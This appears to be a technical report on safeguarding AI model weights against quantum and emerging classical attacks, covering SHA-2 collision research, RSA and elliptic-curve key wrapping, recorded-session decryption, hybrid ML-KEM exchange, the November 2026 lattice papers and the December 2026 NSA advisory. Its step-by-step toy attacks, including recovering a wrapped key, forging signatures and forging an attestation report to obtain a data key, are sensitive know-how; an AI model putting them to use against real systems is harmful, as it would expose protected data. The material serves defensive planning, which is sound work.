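*An Efficient Quantum Collision Search Algorithm and Implications on Symmetric Cryptography* (Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher, 2017) answers part of this objection with a method that needs no large quantum memory. The method takes about 2^(2n/5) time and an ordinary memory of 2^(n/5) entries. For SHA-256, that is about 2^102 steps and 2^51 entries.

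The method considers only inputs whose hashes begin with about 102 zero bits. Grover's algorithm takes about 2^51 rounds to find one such input, and the attacker stores a list of 2^51 of these inputs. The quantum computer then searches the rest of these inputs for a match. Because the list is fairly short, the circuit can compare a candidate with every entry in turn, which takes about as long as producing the candidate. The list would fill about 83 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold.

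The table compares these methods with ordinary searches that use the same number of hardware units. It generously treats a quantum step as no slower than an ordinary hash, with a million steps a second for both:

| Method | Hardware units | Steps in sequence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chailloux and colleagues | 2^51 memory entries | 2^102 | 2 × 10^17 years |
| Ordinary parallel search | 2^51 processors | 2^77 | 4 billion years |
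| Brassard-Høyer-Tapp | 2^85 quantum memory entries | 2^85 | 1.5 trillion years |
| Ordinary parallel search | 2^85 processors | 2^43 | 81 days |

With S units of hardware, both quantum methods take about 2^128/√S steps, while S ordinary processors take 2^128/S. Hosoyamada and Sasaki made this comparison in *Quantum Collision Attacks on Reduced SHA-256 and SHA-512* (2021) and found the quantum trade-off worse.

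A memory entry costs much less than a processor, but even if it cost a trillionth as much, the Brassard-Høyer-Tapp algorithm would still be slower than ordinary processors of the same total cost. The price difference matters more for the 2017 method, whose memory is ordinary storage. If quantum and ordinary steps took equal time, an attacker would need about 50 million ordinary processors to keep up with one quantum computer running that method. But a Grover round with the 2016 circuit would take about 0.14 seconds even with one-microsecond gates, and Amy and colleagues assume that a processor can compute a few million hashes a second. At those speeds, a few hundred processors would be enough.

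Bernstein's conclusion therefore holds when the memory and machines needed for an attack are counted. *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* likewise reports no known quantum collision attack that beats classical ones on relevant measures of resource use. Hosoyamada and Sasaki caution that nobody has proved a better quantum trade-off impossible.

### Attacks on shortened SHA-2

These estimates treat SHA-2 as a black box. As with AES, cryptographers test its design by attacking shortened versions, and in 2026 they made more progress than in the previous decade:

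| | SHA-256 (64 steps) | SHA-512 (80 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical collision attack, ordinary computer | 35 steps | 35 steps |
| Longest collision attack, ordinary computer | 38 steps, time 2^104.3 | 39 steps, time 2^178 |
| Longest quantum collision attack, from 2021 | 38 steps | 39 steps |
| Longest preimage attack, ordinary computer | 47 steps | 51 steps |

The ordinary collision record for SHA-256 had stood at 31 steps since 2013, though that attack was at first only theoretical. *The first practical collision for 31-step SHA-256* describes a later search that found a real example in 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) then reached 37 steps in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, using software to find patterns that earlier researchers had built by hand.

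Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 35-step collision attacks practical for both functions in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. A follow-up in June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, set the records in the second row. It also reduced the complexity of the 36-step attack on SHA-256 to 2^58.1, which is low enough to find a real collision. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) set the preimage records in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*.

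In 2021, ordinary collision attacks reached 31 steps of SHA-256 and 27 of SHA-512, while quantum attacks reached considerably more. In AES, by contrast, quantum attacks cover fewer rounds than ordinary ones because they have to beat Grover's algorithm. Lafontaine and Schrottenloher (2026) explain in *On the Quantum Collision Resistance of HCF Hash Functions* that general quantum collision search gives less than a square-root speedup. An attack that uses Grover's algorithm internally can therefore become competitive on a quantum computer even if its ordinary version isn't.

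Hosoyamada and Sasaki designed a quantum attack on SHA-256 reduced to 38 steps. Researchers could already produce collisions at 38 steps if they could choose the function's starting state, but the standard fixes that state. Hosoyamada and Sasaki modified such a collision to work from about 2^20 starting states, then looked for a first block of data that leads to one of them. This search takes about 2^236 attempts on an ordinary computer, far more than a birthday attack. Grover's algorithm reduces it to about 2^118 rounds, or 2^122 with overheads.

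The quantum attack beats the general method only on machines smaller than about 2^12 units, each large enough to compute SHA-256. Even then it takes at least 2^116 computational steps, so the ordinary attack of June 2026 on 38-step SHA-256 is now much faster. Quantum attacks no longer break more steps of the hash than ordinary attacks do.

The recent advances still leave 26 steps of SHA-256 and 41 of SHA-512 unbroken. Progress also gets harder quickly. Going from 36 to 38 steps of SHA-256 raises the attack time from 2^58 to 2^104, and the same method fails at 39.

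The December 2026 disclosures give no specific reason to distrust SHA-2. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla understands them to include an advance against at least one widely used public-key system. Anthropic and OpenAI said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. One of those standards builds signatures from hash functions and can use SHA-2, so a serious preimage attack on SHA-2 would probably have affected it. The statement is weaker evidence that SHA-2 resists collision attacks, because that kind of signature is designed to stay secure even if collisions are found.

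### Swapping a tampered file for the real one

An outsider who wants to replace a published weight file must find a second preimage, which is infeasible for SHA-256 even with a quantum computer. An insider or supplier who can prepare both files only needs a collision, which is much easier to find but still takes about 2^128 hashes. Either attacker would find it far easier to change the published hash, or to use Shor's algorithm to forge an RSA or elliptic-curve signature on the tampered file.

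Old or shortened hashes are less secure. Hosoyamada and Sasaki mention that researchers broke SHA-1, an older standard, well enough to make two PDFs with the same hash but visibly different contents. Keeping only the first 128 bits of a SHA-256 hash reduces the collision search to 2^64 hashes, which hardware as fast as the entire Bitcoin network would compute in about a tenth of a second. Developers should store and compare the full hash.

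SHA-384 or SHA-512 is worth choosing when a supplier can prepare files in advance and the fingerprint has to remain trustworthy for decades. Even with unlimited quantum memory, a black-box collision attack on SHA-384 would need about 2^128 hash computations, compared with 2^85 for SHA-256. Developers who sell to US national security agencies have a more immediate reason to choose one of these hashes, because the CNSA 2.0 list calls for SHA-384 or SHA-512.

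Using the longer hashes in a new system takes little extra effort. SHA-512 processes 128 bytes in 80 steps, while SHA-256 processes 64 bytes in 64 steps, so hashing a two-terabyte file takes 1.25 trillion steps with SHA-512 and 2 trillion with SHA-256. SHA-384 uses the same process as SHA-512 with different starting values and a shorter output. Many processors have built-in instructions for SHA-256 that make it faster in practice, but a server can check a file with either function while loading it.

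Replacing full-length SHA-256 hashes in an existing store is a low priority. A developer worried about a new mathematical attack on SHA-2 would get more protection by recording a SHA-3 hash beside each SHA-256 hash and checking both, because the two families have different designs.

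## How the encryption key can be exposed in exchange and storage

Searching for a 256-bit AES key would take far more quantum hardware than anyone could build. If RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography protects the key, a thief with a large quantum computer would do better to attack that protection, because Shor's algorithm can break it with a much smaller machine. Whether the thief can do this depends on what they have copied.

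### Four thieves and one weight file

Take the two-terabyte weight file from the earlier example, stored with its wrapped data key beside it. Four thieves have each copied something different:

| What the thief has | What the thief must break | Gain from Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted file | AES-256 (about 2.7 × 10^38 Grover rounds) | None |
| The file and a data key wrapped with AES-256 | AES-256, as above | None |
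| The file and a data key wrapped with RSA or an elliptic curve | One public key | Reads the weights |
| A recording of a session that carried the weights or the data key | The public keys that opened the session | Reads whatever the session carried |

A thief who has only the encrypted file has no public key to attack. If the data key is wrapped with AES, the thief could search for the wrapping key instead, but it is just as hard to find. Finding a wrapping key could open more than one file, although Amazon's key service limits this by deriving a fresh key for each encryption call.

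An RSA-wrapped data key is very different, as a toy example shows. Suppose the public key is n = 33 with the exponent 3, and the data key is the number 5. The software computes 5³ = 125, divides by 33 and stores the remainder, 26, beside the file. A thief with a quantum computer would then:

1. use Shor's algorithm to factor 33 into 3 and 11;
2. compute (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20;
3. find the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, which is 7, the private exponent;
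4. compute 26⁷ mod 33, which is 5, the data key.

Real software adds random padding to the data key and uses a modulus n of at least 2,048 bits, but the steps are the same. The thief also needs the public key, which is usually easy to get because it isn't kept secret. The same attack also exposes every other data key wrapped with that RSA key.

Elliptic-curve wrapping is also vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. The software creates a temporary key pair, combines its private key with the owner's public key to get an AES key, and uses the AES key to encrypt the data key. It stores the temporary public key beside the encrypted data key. Shor's algorithm can recover the owner's private key from the owner's public key. The thief can then combine that private key with the temporary public key to get the same AES key and decrypt the data key.

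A developer could truthfully describe both of these stores as "encrypted at rest with AES-256". Anyone who copied either store and later got access to a large quantum computer could still recover the weights.

Re-wrapping the data key with AES protects the store only against future theft. Anyone who already has the encrypted file and the RSA-wrapped data key could still recover the data key by breaking RSA.

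### Recorded sessions

A thief who records network traffic doesn't have to break into the store at all. What the recording is worth depends on what the developer's software sent:

- **Readable weights inside a secure connection.** Breaking the key exchange gives the thief the weights.
- **A data key.** The thief gets the key but also needs a copy of the encrypted file.
- **A file that the software had already encrypted.** The thief gets AES ciphertext and is no better off than someone who stole the file from storage.

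Many cloud stores offer server-side encryption, in which the customer uploads readable data and the store encrypts it on arrival. The weights are then encrypted at rest, but it is easy to overlook that only the encrypted connection protected them during the upload. Encrypting the file before uploading it avoids relying on the connection alone.

Modern connections use new public keys for every session, so the thief has to run Shor's algorithm once per session. This is a small obstacle, because the estimate that Valsorda cites implies roughly 12 minutes per elliptic-curve key, and at that rate one machine could open a thousand recorded sessions in about eight days. Older versions of TLS also allowed the client to encrypt the session's secret under the server's long-lived RSA key. Breaking that key would open every recorded session that used it this way.

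Cloudflare calls this practice of collecting traffic now to decrypt it later "harvest-now-decrypt-later". Chan (2026) reports in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears mount* that the NSA says adversaries are already doing it. An eavesdropper could keep the recorded traffic for a long time, because a key exchange and the data key sent after it take up only a few kilobytes.

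The date when the recordings will become readable is uncertain. Cloudflare argues that progress in quantum computing, led by neutral-atom machines, has made it much earlier than the usual estimates of 2035 or later. In December 2026, Cloudflare moved its own deadline for fully adopting post-quantum methods from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI (Cloudflare, 2026).

For many weight files, the delay may be enough protection, since a thief who recorded a session in 2026 and decrypted it in 2034 would get an eight-year-old model. The risk is more serious if the recording also contains training data or other secrets that stay sensitive for longer.

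### Key wrapping and key exchange in real systems

Amazon's key-management service can wrap data keys with AES alone, but some AWS setups still use RSA. Some AWS storage software accepts RSA wrapping keys. To import their own wrapping key into the key-management service, customers encrypt it under an RSA public key from the service and upload the result.

When AWS rotates a wrapping key, it leaves the existing data keys and files unchanged. It creates new secret material for future use and keeps the old material so that it can still open those data keys.

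For years, clients and servers using TLS usually agreed on keys through an elliptic-curve exchange, most often X25519. AWS has added a post-quantum option for connections to its key service, but it works only if the customer's software also offers it.

There is a third exchange inside the server. When an NVIDIA H100 GPU runs in confidential-computing mode, the graphics driver sits in a protected virtual machine and has to send the weights to the GPU through ordinary memory, which the machine's operator can read. The driver and the GPU therefore set up an encrypted link:

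1. They open a session with SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating hardware, and the driver checks the GPU's identity.
2. They agree on a secret with an elliptic-curve exchange.
3. Each derives AES-256 keys from the secret.
4. The driver encrypts the weights with AES-GCM and places them in ordinary memory, and the GPU copies and decrypts them.

Only the agreement on the secret is vulnerable to Shor's algorithm, but an operator who recorded it along with the encrypted transfer could eventually recover all the weights. Few thieves could do this, but confidential computing exists largely to protect customers from the operator of a rented machine, so it is fair to judge the design by this attack. A 2025 revision of SPDM added post-quantum methods, which help only if both the GPU's firmware and the driver support them.

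| Step | Method | Vulnerable to Shor's algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service wraps a data key | AES-256-GCM | No |
| Storage software wraps a data key with an RSA key | RSA | Yes |
| TLS session, older setup | Elliptic curve | Yes |
| TLS session, post-quantum setup | Elliptic curve and ML-KEM together | No |
| H100 and driver agree on a secret | Elliptic curve | Yes |
| Bulk transfer after any of these exchanges | AES-GCM | No |

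Hardware is the hardest part of this to change. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. According to Otto, the NSA told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, identify equipment they can't update, and move to TLS 1.3. A developer buying GPUs or hardware security modules should ask whether the supplier can add post-quantum methods through a firmware update.

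### Hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM

The main remedy for recorded sessions is a key exchange that uses ML-KEM, usually alongside an elliptic curve in a hybrid. In TLS 1.3 it works like this:

1. The client sends two public keys, one for X25519 and one for ML-KEM.
2. The server replies with its own X25519 public key. It also picks a random secret, encrypts it under the client's ML-KEM key and sends the result.
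3. Both sides calculate the X25519 secret, and the client decrypts the ML-KEM secret.
4. Both feed the two secrets into a key-derivation function, which produces the session's AES keys.

An eavesdropper needs both the X25519 and ML-KEM secrets to get the AES keys, and Shor's algorithm recovers only the X25519 secret. If someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit, X25519 still protects the session until a quantum computer can break it. ML-KEM would likewise protect the session if the December 2026 disclosures turn out to weaken elliptic curves.

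Post-quantum key exchange adds a negligible amount of data to a transfer of model weights. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) gives the size of an ML-KEM-768 exchange as 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for X25519. Using both adds about a billionth to the size of a two-terabyte transfer.

OMB calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh the added complexity before adopting one. That is reasonable advice for an old system that needs custom work, but it is less persuasive for TLS, where the work is mostly done. Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, as does OpenSSH, a common tool for copying files between servers.

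Even when both machines support ML-KEM, a particular connection may not use it. The machines negotiate the key exchange through TLS, and if one of them doesn't offer ML-KEM, they may use an elliptic curve without warning the user. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that more than 35% of non-automated web traffic used post-quantum encryption, but that figure excludes the automated jobs that usually move weights between servers. A developer has to check the actual connections, and can configure both ends to refuse older key exchanges.

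OMB tells agencies to move key exchange on their most sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and signatures in 2031. It makes sense to move key exchange first because the change doesn't protect sessions that were already recorded.

### Keys without public-key cryptography

A developer can also avoid public keys. In a symmetric-only hierarchy, a hardware security module holds a root key and uses it to protect wrapping keys, which protect the data keys. Staff install a unique AES key on each model server during setup. The key service encrypts a data key under the server's AES key before sending it. Someone who records the delivery gets nothing that Shor's algorithm can attack.

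This suits a small number of machines that all talk to one service. A thousand servers need a thousand keys. If every pair had to communicate directly, they would need 499,500 keys, and staff would have to deliver each one safely.

A thief who extracts a server's long-lived key can decrypt every previously recorded delivery encrypted under it. TLS 1.3 can avoid this weakness by combining a shared symmetric key with a fresh key exchange. An eavesdropper then needs to both break the exchange and obtain the shared key.

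OMB's memo advises that "symmetric-key-based protocols should also be avoided", without explaining why. The advice probably concerns the problem of delivering keys, because it follows a list of methods for key exchange and signatures. It is unlikely to be a warning against wrapping stored keys with AES, because OMB expects key-management services and hardware security modules to stay in use, and NIST still approves AES.

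### Re-encryption under a fresh key

Re-wrapping doesn't change the data key, so it doesn't protect the file if the data key itself is exposed. Suppose a thief records the session that delivered the data key, and the developer later re-wraps the key with AES instead of RSA. If the thief breaks the recorded session years later and copies the file from the store, the recovered data key will still decrypt it.

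To prevent this, the developer has to decrypt the file and encrypt it again under a new random data key. For two terabytes that is little more than a minute of AES work on 16 processor cores, plus the time to read and write the file. The order matters:

1. Switch the connections to a hybrid key exchange and the wrapping to AES. Otherwise the new data key will leak in the same way as the old one.
2. Re-encrypt the file under the new data key.
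3. Delete the old version, including backups, since the old data key still opens every copy of it.

If a thief already has a copy of the encrypted weights and their RSA-wrapped data key, the weights stay secret only until someone breaks the RSA key. This is the best reason to switch the public-key steps to quantum-resistant algorithms early, even for a developer who doubts that a large quantum computer is close.

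### The lattice papers of November 2026

Most of these remedies rely on ML-KEM, and on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published papers that weakened the theory behind it. Unreleased Claude models produced the research. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication.

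ML-KEM relies on a problem called learning with errors. Someone picks secret numbers, publishes equations about them, and adds a small error to each. Take two secret numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and keep only remainders after division by 17. The true equations are

2x + 7y = 7 and 5x + 3y = 13.

With errors of +1 and −1, the published versions are

2x + 7y ≈ 8 and 5x + 3y ≈ 12.

Solving the published equations as if they were exact gives x = 5 and y = 7, which is wrong. With only two unknowns, an attacker could try every possibility. ML-KEM uses between 512 and 1,024 unknowns, and no known method can solve a system of that size in practical time.

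Writing out that many equations in full would be slow, so ML-KEM gives them a regular structure. It arranges the coefficients in a k × k grid of blocks. Each block has 256 rows and 256 columns, but 256 numbers determine all of its entries. The block size, n, is called the degree, and k is called the rank. ML-KEM-768 has a rank of 3, so 2,304 numbers determine all 589,824 coefficients. Cryptographers had long suspected that the structure of these systems, called module lattices, might help an attacker, but the best practical attacks did not use it.

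Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of academic and industry cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly with n than the exponential time of earlier attacks. But it starts from an enormous figure. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512.

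A rough calculation shows how an attack can be faster in theory and useless in practice. Suppose the new attack did take only 2^1000 operations at n = 256, and that earlier attacks take 2^143, NIST's benchmark for this security level. If n grows while k stays fixed, the exponent of the earlier attacks grows in proportion to n, and that of the new one in proportion to (log n)²:

| Degree n | Earlier attacks | New attack, on a generous assumption |
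|---|---|---|
| 256 (used in ML-KEM) | 2^143 | 2^1000 |
| 512 | 2^286 | 2^1266 |
| 1,024 | 2^572 | 2^1563 |
| 2,048 | 2^1144 | 2^1891 |
| 4,096 | 2^2288 | 2^2250 |

On these assumptions, the new attack overtakes the old ones at a degree of about 4,000, where all of them are infeasible. The real crossover would come at a higher degree, because 2^1000 is too low a starting point. Ryan notes that the lattice standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

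ML-KEM also gets its stronger versions by raising k and leaving n at 256. The new attack's exponent grows with k, so these versions are harder for it to break. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote before the paper appeared that structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson says the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack scales with rank.

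### What outside cryptographers advised

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. Ryan advised people already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Two days after publishing its papers, Anthropic joined seven other companies in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which urged organisations to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible.

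However, CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advised adopters to choose the highest security level their application can support. For weight transfers, that means ML-KEM-1024, which takes about 3 kilobytes per exchange.

With a practical version of the lattice attack, someone who had recorded a session protected by ML-KEM could break the key exchange and recover the session's AES keys, whatever their length. The attack would not help a thief who has only an encrypted file, with or without an AES-wrapped data key, because AES is not based on lattices.

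The usual hybrid, which normally pairs a lattice method with an elliptic curve, would be little help in that case, although Aaronson took some comfort from the fact that systems rarely use lattice methods alone. Anthropic's attack needs a large quantum computer, and anyone who had one could also break the elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm. This hybrid guards against attacks by ordinary computers, and Anthropic reported no improvement in those.

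CIRG therefore encourages hybrids whose parts rely on different mathematics. NIST has chosen a backup called HQC, which doesn't use lattices. Unstructured lattices are another option, and CIRG regards Anthropic's other findings as evidence in their favour. Years ago, Aaronson asked why the standards didn't use them and accept larger keys. Larger keys matter for web pages, which open many short connections, but hardly matter for weights. An exchange with the smallest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured design, takes about 19 kilobytes, or one hundred-millionth of the two-terabyte file.

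## Signatures and attestation

Even if a key-management service wraps its keys with AES and uses a hybrid key exchange, it still has to determine which machines may have the data key. It often does this by checking a digital signature, and most signatures in use rely on RSA or elliptic curves. Someone who could forge one might get the key from the service without breaking any encryption.

### What a signature proves

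To sign a file, software hashes it and combines the hash with the signer's private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key. The toy RSA key from the previous section (modulus 33, public exponent 3, private exponent 7) can also sign. Suppose a weight file's hash is the number 5:

1. The developer computes 5⁷ mod 33, which is 14, and publishes 14 as the signature.
2. A server computes 14³ mod 33, which is 5.
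3. The server hashes the file, also gets 5, and accepts it.

A thief who factors 33 can calculate the private exponent. If a tampered file has the hash 6, the thief computes 6⁷ mod 33, which is 30. The server accepts 30 as the signature because 30³ mod 33 is 6. Nothing distinguishes this forgery from a real signature. Shor's algorithm would allow the same attack on elliptic-curve signatures, including the Ed25519 signatures that suit the CryptoTensors format.

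A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed a file with this hash. It doesn't show that the model is safe or that the file is the latest version. An attacker could swap in an old release with a known flaw, and its original signature would still be valid. Putting a version number in the signed data lets a server refuse old releases.

Chips use signatures in the same way to check their firmware, the built-in software that starts them. The manufacturer stores a public key, or its hash, in the chip, and the chip runs only firmware with a matching signature.

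### How attestation releases a data key

A key service can't inspect a distant server, so it relies on a signed report from the server's processor. The main content of the report is the measurement, a hash that depends on all the software the machine has loaded. Before each piece of software starts, the machine hashes it and updates the measurement:

new measurement = H(old measurement, hash of the next piece).

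Changing any piece, or the order in which they load, gives a different final value. The release of a data key then goes roughly like this:

1. The key service sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. Protected software on the server creates a temporary key pair and passes the public key to the chip.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the temporary public key.
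4. The service checks the signature and then a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who owns a public key. The manufacturer's root key signs the certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate for the chip.
5. The service compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
6. It encrypts the data key under the temporary public key and sends it.

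The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. Including the temporary key prevents the intruder from obtaining the data key by forwarding another machine's genuine report, because only that machine can decrypt the reply.

### Getting the key with a forged report

Suppose an attacker has copied an encrypted weight file and has used Shor's algorithm to recover the private key behind the manufacturer's root certificate. The attacker doesn't need a confidential-computing chip:

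1. On an ordinary computer, the attacker creates a key pair and signs certificates that describe it as belonging to a genuine chip.
2. The attacker asks the service for the data key and receives a random number.
3. The attacker writes a report that contains the approved measurement, the random number and a temporary public key of the attacker's own, and signs it.
4. The service finds nothing wrong and sends the data key. The attacker decrypts the weights.

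The attack never touches AES-256, so a longer AES key would not help. How much an attacker can fake depends on which private key they recover:

| Private key | What the attacker can fake |
|---|---|
| The developer's signing key | Tampered weights that pass the signature check |
| One chip's attestation key | Reports from that chip |
| The manufacturer's root or intermediate key | Reports from any number of chips that don't exist |
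| The manufacturer's firmware key | Firmware that genuine chips will run |

A developer can make this attack harder without new cryptography. The service can keep a list of the chips the developer uses and refuse all others, so that an attacker has to recover the key of a listed chip. It can also require a separate login and accept requests only from the developer's own network. Logging every release might expose a forger, whereas someone who decrypts a recording offline leaves no trace.

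### Forgeries can't reach back in time

A recorded key exchange stays vulnerable even after the developer replaces the key exchange method, but a forged attestation report works only if the service still accepts the old signature method when the attacker presents it. Replacing the signature method in time therefore protects the developer against forgery.

Leaving signatures until later is risky, though. Replacing them takes longer because some of the keys are in hardware, so waiting until a break is close could be too late. An attacker may also find a break before defenders hear of it.

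Old signatures also lose their value as evidence. Suppose a developer signs a model's hash in 2026 so that an auditor can later confirm which model it tested. Once the signature method is broken, anyone could forge a signature that appears to date from 2026. A copy of the hash in a public log from 2026 would still show which file existed then.

### The algorithms in current chips

The main confidential-computing chips all use signatures that a large quantum computer could forge:

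| Hardware | Signature on the report | Signatures on the certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors (SGX and TDX) | Elliptic curve, P-256 | Elliptic curve, P-256 |
| AMD processors (SEV-SNP) | Elliptic curve, P-384 | RSA, 4,096 bits |
| NVIDIA H100 GPUs | Elliptic curve, P-384 | Elliptic curve, P-384 |

P-256 and P-384 are NIST curves with 256-bit and 384-bit keys. The longer key adds little protection against Shor's algorithm. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, recalls that when he founded Google's certificate business, engineers expected a quantum computer to break both curves at about the same time, so they chose P-256 for its speed.

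The difference in curve size would matter if someone found an attack for ordinary computers that broke only the smaller curve, which Intel uses to sign its reports. A server with H100s also needs an Intel or AMD processor, and the weights pass through that processor's protected memory on their way to the GPU. An attacker who could forge only the Intel report could attach a genuine H100, which would supply a genuine NVIDIA report, and read the weights before they reached the GPU.

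### The NSA advisory of December 2, 2026

Until late 2026, planners mostly assumed that these signatures would hold until someone built a large quantum computer. On December 2, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a warning about discoveries by AI companies. The warning put that assumption in doubt, although the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who found such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

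*NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the NSA identified neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk. Three days later, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited press reports that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the NSA's warning. These findings were separate from the lattice papers Anthropic published on November 30.

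The NSA's advisory told operators to look in particular for:

- elliptic curves other than P-384 and the still larger P-521;
- EdDSA, the family of signatures that includes Ed25519;
- DSA, an older signature method;
- outdated forms of Diffie-Hellman key exchange;
- pairing-based cryptography, a specialised use of elliptic curves.

For systems that can't move to post-quantum signatures yet, the advisory accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys. It allows 2,048-bit RSA where older equipment needs it, but does not list P-256 as an interim option.

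### Chrome's deadline for P-256

On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that starting March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. Chrome will then show a full-page warning to visitors of any site whose certificate depends on such a key. The announcement mentions "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks" but doesn't explain why Google singled out P-256.

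The change is large. Hurst counted 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys and found that about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on one of them. Google's certificate business accounts for 15 of those 23 percentage points, so Google took on most of the work.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also announced a move away from P-256. The German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes two Mozilla cryptographers, who wrote that nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were. They assumed the attack runs on ordinary computers and thought well-resourced states could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. The weights of a leading AI model would probably be such a target.

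Chrome's deadline covers public certificate authorities, but a key service that checks an Intel report relies on Intel's own root certificate, so the deadline doesn't affect attestation. P-256 reports will keep working after March 2027 unless Intel and the developer change what the service accepts.

### Whether 256-bit curves are weaker than expected

By December 5, nobody had publicly confirmed which algorithms the discoveries affect. On the day of the advisory, Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves, meaning P-256 and Curve25519 (the basis of X25519 and Ed25519), were probably broken or much weaker than expected. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, drew a similar conclusion from the list. He later added that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken, but he didn't know the details. He also warned that cryptographers call a method broken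 when it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness.

One innocent explanation for the list is that Google simply followed the NSA, since Google recommends certificates that meet the NSA's older standard. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports the cryptographer Adam Back's point that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015.

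But this doesn't explain why the NSA treats 2,048-bit RSA more leniently. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that NIST rates P-256 as equal to 3,072-bit RSA, so P-256 should be safer. The NSA might have made the exception because some old systems support only 2,048-bit RSA, while few support P-256 but not P-384. Chrome plans to reject P-256 authority keys but keep accepting 2,048-bit RSA ones, which Garrett thinks points to a real weakness.

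Google's willingness to replace so many of its own certificates supports Garrett's reading. A real weakness in P-256 seems more likely than not. The evidence of a weakness in Curve25519 is thinner because it comes mainly from the NSA's list.

The only figure for the size of the weakness is a rumour. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve is a birthday search of about 2^128 steps. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, had heard speculation that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3, and leaves RSA unchanged:

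| Curve | Security before | Security if the rumour is true |
|---|---|---|
| P-256, Curve25519 | 128 bits | about 85 bits |
| P-384 | 192 bits | 128 bits |

Cook roughly estimates that an 85-bit attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. For comparison, the Bitcoin network at its 2021 speed would compute 2^85 hashes in about three days, although a step of an elliptic-curve attack takes much longer than a hash.

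The number of steps is unknown, and so is what an attacker needs besides the public key, a question int08h raises in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). If the attack needs many signatures from one device, a chip that signs thousands of attestation reports would be more exposed than a root key that signs a few certificates. If it needs one enormous table for the whole curve, breaking the first key would take a lot of computation, but breaking later keys might take little.

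RSA may not be safe either, since Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, included it in his warning. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Prince confirms that he received a briefing. He may also have had quantum computers in mind, but developers shouldn't treat RSA as more than a stopgap.

### AES and SHA-2 in the disclosures

No official statement or analysis described here names AES or SHA-2 as affected. Cook mentions AES only as a benchmark for other methods. Schneier's source said other things were safe "for now".

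The silence is limited evidence, because the NSA didn't say what the discoveries were. Its advice is more informative, because the advisory points operators of national security systems to CNSA 2.0, which still relies on AES-256 and on SHA-384 or SHA-512. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend a cipher to its most sensitive users just after learning that the cipher was weak.

### ML-DSA

The NSA and Valsorda both recommend ML-DSA as the main replacement for older signatures. Like ML-KEM, it relies on equations with small errors. The signer has a secret s and an error e, both small, and publishes A and t = As + e. In ML-DSA these are grids and lists of numbers, but single numbers can show how it works. For example, if we take remainders after division by 101, then A = 37, s = 2 and e = 1 give t = 75.

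1. The signer picks a random mask, y = 20, and computes w = Ay = 740, which leaves 33.
2. The signer hashes the message together with the leading digit of w, which is 3. The result is the challenge, c. Suppose it is 1.
3. The signer computes z = y + cs = 22. The signature is z and c.
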